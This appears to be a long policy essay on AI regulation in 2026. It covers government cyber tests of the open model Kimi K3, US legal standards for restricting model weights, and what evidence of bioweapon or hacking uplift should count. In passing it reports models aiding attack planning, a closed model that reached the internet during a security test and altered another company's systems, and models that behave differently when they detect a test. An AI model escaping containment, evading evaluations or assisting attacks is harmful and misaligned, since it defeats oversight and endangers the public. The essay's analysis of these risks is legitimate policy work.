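Suppose a trial finds that 30 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model's help, compared with 6 of 100 without it, and nobody has attempted an attack. Amodei would presumably let the government block the release, since in June he called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The signers' position is unclear because they don't define "demonstrated". They could accept the same decision if a measured gain in ability counts, but if only real victims count, the developer could publish the weights and the government would have to wait for an attack. Leaving the term undefined may have made the letter easier for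 235 organisations to sign.

Amodei's July statement is also vague, because he didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model can pass a test with its safeguards in place, but an open model has to be safe without them because anyone can remove them. A fair test might therefore permit a closed model and block an open one with the same dangerous ability. For developers of the most capable open models, mandatory testing could work much like a ban. Amodei pointed to research on training methods that might make open models safer, which would narrow this difference if it succeeds.

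MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea but would ban any model that fails its safety assessment. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly suggests requiring all models to pass tests before entering the American market. Even some people who want more open models accept such a condition. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American labs publish open weights on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the labs could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

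### Commercial interests

Many signers make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Meta and Mistral publish open weights themselves. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers to cheap open ones. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* describes the two leading closed labs as under huge financial pressure before their expected share listings. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

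These interests don't fully predict what people said. Amodei rejected the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly, though he asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI eventually signed the letter, although Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism".

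### The government test of K3

On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested K3 on two kinds of hacking task.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

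The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave K3 initial access to the network and let it try ten times. The table includes GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking before K3. Its ExploitBench scores are the exact figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

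| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | None reported | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work.

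Opponents of restriction can find these results reassuring. K3 never achieved full code execution, and on average it got only about halfway through a network that had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route for attackers that the designers had built on purpose. Defenders with access to the leading closed models have much better tools. K3 added only about 8 percentage points and six steps to what people could already do with GLM-5.2, so its marginal risk looks modest.

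Advocates of restriction can point to the one complete attack, carried out by a model that anyone would soon be able to download. Only four models had finished the simulation in earlier tests, and all of them were closed. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. This is a very rough estimate, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent. On a real network, repeated failures might also alert the defenders.

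The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so a criminal with an ordinary account wouldn't get the performance behind the 76.2 percent score. This makes the gap between K3 and the American models less reassuring than it looks. The assessment doesn't compare K3 with a closed model that has its safeguards on, which would be the useful comparison for judging what that criminal could do.

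The gap between open and closed models is more useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. In July, before the K3 results, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this finding doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

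The K3 assessment did not cover biology, so it provides no evidence for or against Amodei's main example. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Brookings complained in its August essay that people who want to restrict Chinese models cite threats to national security "with little to no supporting evidence". That was too strong, because CAISI had already published several reports that found weak safeguards and security flaws in Chinese models. But the reports covered what the models could do and didn't show that they had caused harm, so whether the findings count depends again on what "demonstrated" means.

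The US government's standard for restricting models is hard to identify. In June it restricted Fable 5 over one reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards. In July its testers found that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking at all, but it took no comparable action. K3's lower ability justifies some of the difference. Moonshot was also a foreign company, so an order like the one in June could not have stopped it from publishing. But officials had never said what test result would justify a restriction, so each side could choose the comparison that supported its position.

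### Could a limit work after release?

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that model weights are a poor target for controls because people can copy them endlessly at almost no cost. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict exports to the company but wouldn't stop Americans from downloading its free model. He thinks a ban would mostly shield a few American firms from competition. He would rather have the companies that sell access to models watch for abuse. Such monitoring could catch distillation and misuse of closed models, but it wouldn't catch someone who runs K3 privately.

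MacCarthy replies that an attacker still has to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can apply to all of them. He compares the ban to gun laws, which he says have improved public safety even though some criminals evade them.

He underestimates how easily people can share files elsewhere, but K3's size makes his argument stronger than it would be for most open models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people would therefore have to rent servers to run it, whereas Stable Diffusion runs on a consumer machine. A well-funded group could still buy the hardware or use a foreign host, and smaller models will probably match K3 eventually.

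Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks that controls can work after a model's weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints".

| Measure | Whom it would hinder | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Law-abiding American companies | Attackers |
| Ban on American hosting and downloads | Casual users and people who need rented servers | Existing copies and foreign hosts |
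| Power to block a model before publication | Everyone, if the developer obeys | Developers in countries that don't take part |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Developers of future models | K3 and every other model already released |

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends that the government test Chinese models and publish the results before restricting who may host them. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Testing first makes sense for hosting, which a government can restrict at any time. But delaying a release is valuable because it preserves the government's option of keeping the weights private, and the government loses that option if the weights are released before testing finishes.

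Only the Chinese government could have compelled Moonshot to keep K3's weights private. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open models, and he doubts it will stay comfortable for long with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Amodei and MacCarthy both think the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, because these threaten both.

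### What Washington had done by December 2026

By early December the US government had imposed no general ban on open weights or on Chinese models. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, finished in August, applies to closed ones. It explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The government's review process therefore covers only models that developers can withdraw after release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently be exempt from review.

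The Commerce Department instead tried to slow the training of future Chinese models. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November and restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. The rule may make K3's successors harder to train, but it does not affect K3 itself.

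Officials were also discussing a disclosure rule, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 20 November. American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. The rule would affect Airbnb, for example, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage companies from relying on these models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

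Such a notice would show customers where a model came from, but not how dangerous it is. In August, Just Security had called such labels meaningless without thorough public evaluations.

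## What US law requires as proof before a model is restricted

American law has no general rule about how much harm a government must prove before it restricts an AI model. A state that restricts speech because of its content may need proof that the speech directly causes harm. A federal agency that regulates a dangerous product usually needs only a reasoned case that the danger is significant. The Commerce Department can often impose an export control without defending its evidence in court. No American court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech, so it is unclear which standard would apply to open weights.

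### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment limits how far federal and state governments can restrict speech. Where no speech or other fundamental right is at stake, courts uphold almost any law that a legislature could rationally have thought useful. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court said such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If model weights aren't speech, Congress could therefore restrict their publication without demonstrating any harm.

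The closest precedents involve computer code. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. Fletcher (1999), writing for the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Her reasoning depended on cryptographers' use of source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the opinion isn't binding.

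Two other appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but gave the government more room to restrict it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, which a law professor wanted to post online. The court said national security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back because the record didn't show whether it did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The ban applied whether or not anyone had used the program to pirate a film, because Congress had aimed it at what the code did rather than what it communicated.

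A 2026 ruling puts more of the burden on whoever publishes the code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing untraceable guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers code only when the restricted use communicates ideas. She observed that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even if doing so may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. Courts must consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

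The company had described its files too vaguely for the court to apply this test, and had turned down a chance to add detail, so it lost before New Jersey had to prove that printed guns had harmed anyone. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code needs "additional indicia of expressiveness" to qualify.

Weights look more functional than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree, since nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and debate. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and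 say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in Bernstein's case. This overstates the precedent because, as Krause notes, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment protects both source code and object code when programmers share them.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, disagrees, arguing that developers make protected expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about what to show users as editorial judgement. But Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* presents the same decision as a warning, because almost every justice doubted whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that setting. Whether a chatbot's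 answers are speech is also undecided. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the parties then settled.

The developer of an open-weight model would have a better claim than Defense Distributed had, because it could document in detail that researchers download weights to study and modify them. But most people download weights to run the model. Courts may well adopt the middle position of *Junger* and *Corley*, treating the publication of weights as partly expressive and allowing the government to restrict it with reasonably good evidence.

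### Real harms and predicted harms

When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. When a law is neutral about content and restricts speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important interest and burden no more speech than necessary by a substantial margin. First Amendment questions can arise even when a law doesn't restrict a model. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment.

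The best-known statement about evidence under intermediate scrutiny comes from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations because it feared that many stations would otherwise fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law will reduce them "in a direct and material way". The Court also accepted that legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence, so this standard is less strict than a demand for demonstrated harm. After 18 months of further fact-finding in a lower court, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four, because Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

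Strict scrutiny is much harder to satisfy. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had psychological studies linking the games to aggression. Writing for the majority, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the studies showed correlation at best, and that the effects were small and no different from those of other media, including cartoons. California had to show a "direct causal link", he wrote, and because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". This is a strict rule-in standard. California asked for the deference that Congress received in *Turner*, but the Court refused because the cable law in that case was neutral about content.

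In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny to a California law against deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after making a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI version of her voice. Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose serious risks to elections, but in October 2024 he blocked most of the law, partly because it covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects and required no actual harm. He struck it down in August 2025. The case concerned what people say with AI, so it offers only indirect guidance on which models they may download.

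Courts have accepted much weaker proof when the danger involves foreign enemies. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations. The challengers wanted to teach one such group, the Kurdish PKK, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law, but the Court accepted the government's judgement that even this help could free resources for violence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials trying to prevent imminent harms to national security are "not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

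The Court took a similar approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), upholding a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. The justices found it reasonable to infer that China might obtain data about American users, even if it had not yet done so. They also declined to consider classified evidence that TikTok couldn't see. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for future AI regulation.

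That may be too optimistic. The law in *Humanitarian Law Project* left people free to speak independently in support of the same groups, and *TikTok* concerned a company that a foreign adversary could influence. A ban on publishing an American model's weights wouldn't resemble either case. Even a restriction on Kimi K3 would fit *TikTok* imperfectly, because the danger there came from ByteDance's continuing control of the app, and Moonshot has no such control over K3's weights.

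### Licences before publication

Another difficulty with a licence requirement is that it stops publication before anyone has shown that the publication is unlawful, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licences for releasing AI models, even if the First Amendment protects the models, as long as the licensing system has procedural safeguards. The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, obtain a prompt court ruling, and bear the burden of proving that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.

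The burden-of-proof rule is a serious problem for advocates of a rule-out standard, because if model weights had the same protection as films, the government couldn't simply make a developer prove that a model is safe. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

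In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because it reduces the risk of losing in court. Deadlines, published criteria and a quick appeal would also make licensing fairer, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

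Mark and Scher think the government would need much stronger evidence to keep AI research secret. It would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren found such a threat in a magazine's unpublished article on how hydrogen bombs work, drawn largely from public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He temporarily blocked publication, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

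Warren relied on the two ideas behind most arguments for restricting open weights, that even public information can help someone cause harm and that some mistakes can't be undone. But his ruling was only preliminary and came from a trial court, and nobody disputed that hydrogen bombs can kill millions. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. As with GPT-2, it made little difference that one publisher held back once others were willing to publish.

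### What an agency has to show

If free speech protections don't block a restriction, the proof a federal agency needs depends largely on the wording of the statute it is enforcing. The leading case on significant risk is *Industrial Union v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, on the assumption that no level was safe. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit because OSHA had not first found that the old one left workers facing a significant risk.

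The benzene decision didn't require proof of past injuries at the exposure level in question. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA did not have to support its finding with "anything approaching scientific certainty". The agency could err on the side of protection if reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

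*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) gives more support to early action. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The agency couldn't isolate how much of the harm came from petrol, because people also absorb lead from food, paint and other sources. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order 5–4. The court refused to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain. It also reasoned that danger depends on the probability and size of a harm, so a small chance of a very great harm may be enough.

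Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess agencies' scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants on the assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court said judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Supporters of AI regulation could cite this decision, but the Commission used its prediction to allow the plants, so an agency that judged open-weight models safe on limited evidence could expect the same deference.

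Even when courts defer to an agency, the agency must explain its decision. President Reagan's administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars, saying it was uncertain whether the seatbelts would help. In the *State Farm* decision of 1983, the Supreme Court found this arbitrary, partly because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency may act when the data don't settle a question, but can't merely recite "substantial uncertainty" as its justification. An agency therefore can't restrict an AI model, or repeal a restriction, by citing uncertainty alone.

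An agency also needs authority from Congress, however good its evidence is. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. Under the "major questions doctrine", judges also expect clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would need a new law, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. The evidence may also go out of date, as the comparison in the 2025 laboratory trial did.

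Congress could settle much of the argument over demonstrated harm in how it words the law. If the law covered models that "may endanger" the public, an agency could act on forecasts and tests, but if it covered only models that "have caused" serious injury, the agency would have to wait until such an injury had occurred.

### Two courts on Anthropic

The most detailed rulings on the government's evidence about an AI company came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026, officials labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The rulings concern those actions, not the June order that took two Claude models offline.

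In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August for the company on most of its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. In it, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the claim that the company's public criticism made it untrustworthy. The relevant statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and the court found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, even after "according maximum deference".

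The court also applied the *State Farm* test. Officials had not seriously considered less intrusive measures, as the statute required, and their explanation had changed during the lawsuit. The day after the label became final, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The court concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext for punishing a critic.

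The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in a separate case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. In September a divided panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

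Neither case does much to establish how dangerous a model must be before the government can restrict it, since a buyer may reject a product for many reasons. But the cases do show that it can be hard to predict whether courts will defer to the government on national security. The main lesson of the California ruling is that officials should gather their evidence before they act, and that they will struggle to defend singling out one company over a risk its competitors share.

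### Why export controls mostly escape review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the main provisions of federal law on public comment and judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to set aside an export control merely because the evidence was thin or the explanation poor, as it could with an ordinary regulation under *State Farm*. Without this exemption, officials would probably have faced similar questions about the June order.

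A challenger can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, or that officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The second argument rarely succeeds, as the Supreme Court noted in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, argued that the order exceeded the Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives this argument good support. Under the department's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code counts as an export, but giving them object code doesn't. Someone can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, much as distillation can copy some of a model's abilities. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code an export,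 it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

This argument would be much weaker for open weights, because people who download them receive the model itself. The department would also face other obstacles. Its rules exempt widely disseminated software, and in May 2025 it rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights. It could write a new rule without the usual public comment, but the First Amendment would still apply.

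### A licence for open weights

Suppose a federal agency requires a licence to publish the weights of any model that outperforms most virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and it refuses a licence to an American developer. The agency has the test score and one laboratory trial in which novices gained no significant benefit from AI. It also has expert forecasts that releasing such models would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Nobody is known to have attempted an attack with such a model.

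The same evidence would count differently under each standard.

| Evidence | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Review of an agency under a precautionary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | Shows an ability, not a direct link to harm | Supports an inference that the danger is real | Strong, if the agency explains why the test matters |
| Null laboratory trial | Makes the proof ambiguous, which counts against the government | Weakens the inference, but doesn't defeat it | Fatal if the agency ignores it |
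| Expert forecasts | Little weight, except perhaps on national security | Useful alongside other evidence | Acceptable if the experts are reputable and give their reasons |
| No incident | Suggests that there is no actual problem yet | Not decisive, as in *TikTok* | Not decisive, as in *Ethyl* |

A court applying strict scrutiny would probably strike down the licence. It could choose this standard if it decided that weights are speech and that the agency was restricting them because of what the model tells people about biology. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but under *Brown* the government would need to show a direct causal link, and its only experiment did not show one. The developer could also point to less restrictive measures, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders. The government's best reply would be to cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, but it would have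 to explain why a decision about helping known terrorist groups should cover publication to everyone.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the case would be close. If Congress had held hearings and heard from the forecasters, a court could find its prediction reasonable even though no attack had occurred. The government could explain that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. *Turner* also requires the government to show that the licence would reduce the danger "in a direct and material way", which might be harder. If anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model, the licence might burden American developers and hardly affect terrorists.

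If weights aren't speech, the licence's survival in court would depend mainly on whether Congress had authorised it. If no statute did, a court would almost certainly strike it down, however good the evidence. If a statute covered models that may endanger the public, a court would probably uphold the licence, provided that the agency dealt honestly with the trial that found no effect and considered alternatives.

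The forecasts would matter more under a statute that required a "significant risk." If every epidemic killed 100,000 Americans, the forecast increase would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year among about 340 million people. Over 45 years, which OSHA treats as a working life, each person's added chance of death would be about 1 in 6,300, well below the one in a thousand that Stevens suggested. If every epidemic killed a million Americans, the chance would be about 1 in 630. But Stevens was discussing a chemical that harms individual workers, and a court could reasonably judge a sudden national disaster differently.

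The Commerce Department could instead treat posting the weights online as an export, as it did with encryption software in the 1990s. No court would ask whether the department had explained the null trial, so the control would probably survive a challenge based only on weak evidence. But if weights are speech, the lack of review would count against the control. Bernstein won partly because the encryption rules gave applicants no firm deadline and no meaningful appeal to a court. A secret letter with no published criteria would be even harder to defend. If a court followed Krause and found the weights purely functional, the developer would lose the free-speech argument, and the control would probably stand even if the department never published its evidence.

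## What evidence short of a catastrophe could satisfy the demand

If Congress sets a standard of proof for restricting AI models, somebody still has to decide which findings would meet it. A demand for demonstrated harm is workable for catastrophic harm only if some finding could satisfy it before the catastrophe happens. One way to check is to imagine the best evidence that researchers or police could plausibly obtain and consider how a sceptic might object.

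An objection is reasonable if it points to something someone could check, but not if it would apply equally to every finding short of mass deaths.

### Findings a sceptic could dispute

Suppose a trial with several hundred novices in each group finds that 30 percent complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with a model and 6 percent without it. A sceptic could object that test results may not carry over to the real world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The sceptic could therefore reasonably ask for another trial that covers a stage the first one left out, such as obtaining materials.

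It isn't reasonable to insist that trial participants make and release a real weapon, because no trial could meet that standard. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes that experiment as ideal but explains that nobody could run it.

Staged tests are easier to dispute. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how far the investigators would have got with a search engine alone.

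A foiled plot would add evidence about a real attacker. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI, but the ICCT notes that the details are still secret. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) recounts an Anthropic report that people in Yemen used Claude Code to work on missiles, including one with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The report is worrying, but it doesn't show that the missiles work or that their designers needed Claude.

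A case would be more persuasive if police seized a dangerous virus, along with chat logs in which a model corrects the mistake that had held the suspect up for months. A sceptic could object that he might have found the correction elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving a harmless version of the problem to novices who can use only a search engine. If only 2 out of 50 solve it, the model probably mattered.

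The sceptic might argue instead that existing defences are good enough because police stopped the plot. By that reasoning, no foiled plot could ever count as evidence, and only a successful attack would. How police found the suspect is a more useful question. If an AI company noticed his requests and reported him, the arrest is reassuring about closed models but not about open ones, whose developers can't see what users ask.

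What a near miss shows likewise depends on why the attack failed. If an attacker releases a virus that doesn't spread because a DNA company refused his most important order, the case is evidence that screening works, but if it doesn't spread because his freezer broke down, everyone else was just lucky. Investigators can often establish the cause, and a sceptic who finds both cases equally reassuring is making the mistake that engineers made with *Challenger*'s early flights.

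Even a small attack might not settle the argument. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) finds that after the attacks of September 2001, terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. A ricin poisoning that killed four people would fit this pattern, whether or not a chatbot had helped. But if an untrained person made a contagious virus with a model's help, and only four people died because the first patients happened to reach a good hospital early, the number of deaths would be a poor measure of the danger. Demanding more deaths as proof would then amount to demanding a catastrophe.

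### What would persuade advocates to drop a restriction

Advocates of precaution should face the same test. After the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant uplift, they could reply that the participants were unpractised, the models were already out of date, the trial was small, and it covered only one route to a weapon. Each point is fair, and researchers could check it. But advocates could use the points together to explain away any null result, because there will always be a newer model and another route.

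Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous ability in a model. A restriction that lasts until someone completely rules out the danger would therefore probably be permanent.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring score on an automated test. It is a weaker reason to distrust a trial in which hundreds of people ask for ordinary laboratory help over several weeks, since little in their questions would show the model that it was being tested.

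Most null results go out of date when a better model appears, but one from a trial that also tested expert human advice might last. Karnofsky suggests experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by chat. Adding such a group to a laboratory trial would show how much good advice could help. Suppose that 6 percent of novices succeed with the internet, 7 percent with a model, and 8 percent with a virologist answering their messages. Novices would then be failing for some reason other than a lack of remote advice, and a better chatbot probably would not help them much either. That result would support 1a3orn's Blocker Principle, and advocates should then drop restrictions meant to keep novices from getting help with that work.

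If the virologist raised the success rate to 40 percent, the model's poor result would be only temporarily reassuring, because models are getting better at giving the same advice. A future model might also know more than any one virologist, and it would be available at all hours. Even so, this experiment seems the most worthwhile of those discussed here, because its result could count against either side.

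### Three versions of the demand

Some people who demand demonstrated harm name the evidence they want beforehand, for example by promising to support a restriction if a trial shows a gain of ten percentage points. This version of the demand is workable even when the potential harm is catastrophic, as long as someone can obtain the evidence before an irreversible release. Critics may think ten points is too high, but the two sides are then arguing about a specific threshold.

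Others, such as the signers of the July 2026 industry letter, ask for evidence without saying what would count. They may be sincere, but researchers don't know what to look for, and a sceptic can find a new objection to each result. This version of the demand is unusable for catastrophic harm until its supporters name a finding that would change their minds.

A few people would accept only a catastrophe that has already happened as evidence. Nobody can defend this standard as a way to prevent catastrophes. Someone could hold it consistently by believing that restrictions never work or that they do more damage than a pandemic would. But then more evidence of harm wouldn't change their mind, and it would be more honest to defend that belief directly.

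Naming the evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, describes commitments it says people would have agreed to in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model seemed deceptive. It argues that companies should now pause because models have since done, or nearly done, everything on such a list. It is fair to complain that standards have shifted, but nobody signed these commitments, and they are easy to write after the fact.

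Early thresholds can also be wrong. In the 2025 forecasting survey, experts expected the risk of a major epidemic to rise fivefold once AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Yet novices who could use o3, a model that had reached that level, gained little in the laboratory. A restriction triggered by that test would probably have come too early. People need to be able to revise a threshold, but they should do so before they know the next result.

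### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specified protections in place if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. The ability that triggers the promise is called a tripwire. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, points out that people can agree on such a promise while disagreeing about when the ability will arrive. Anyone who thinks it is decades away should expect the promise to require little more than testing.

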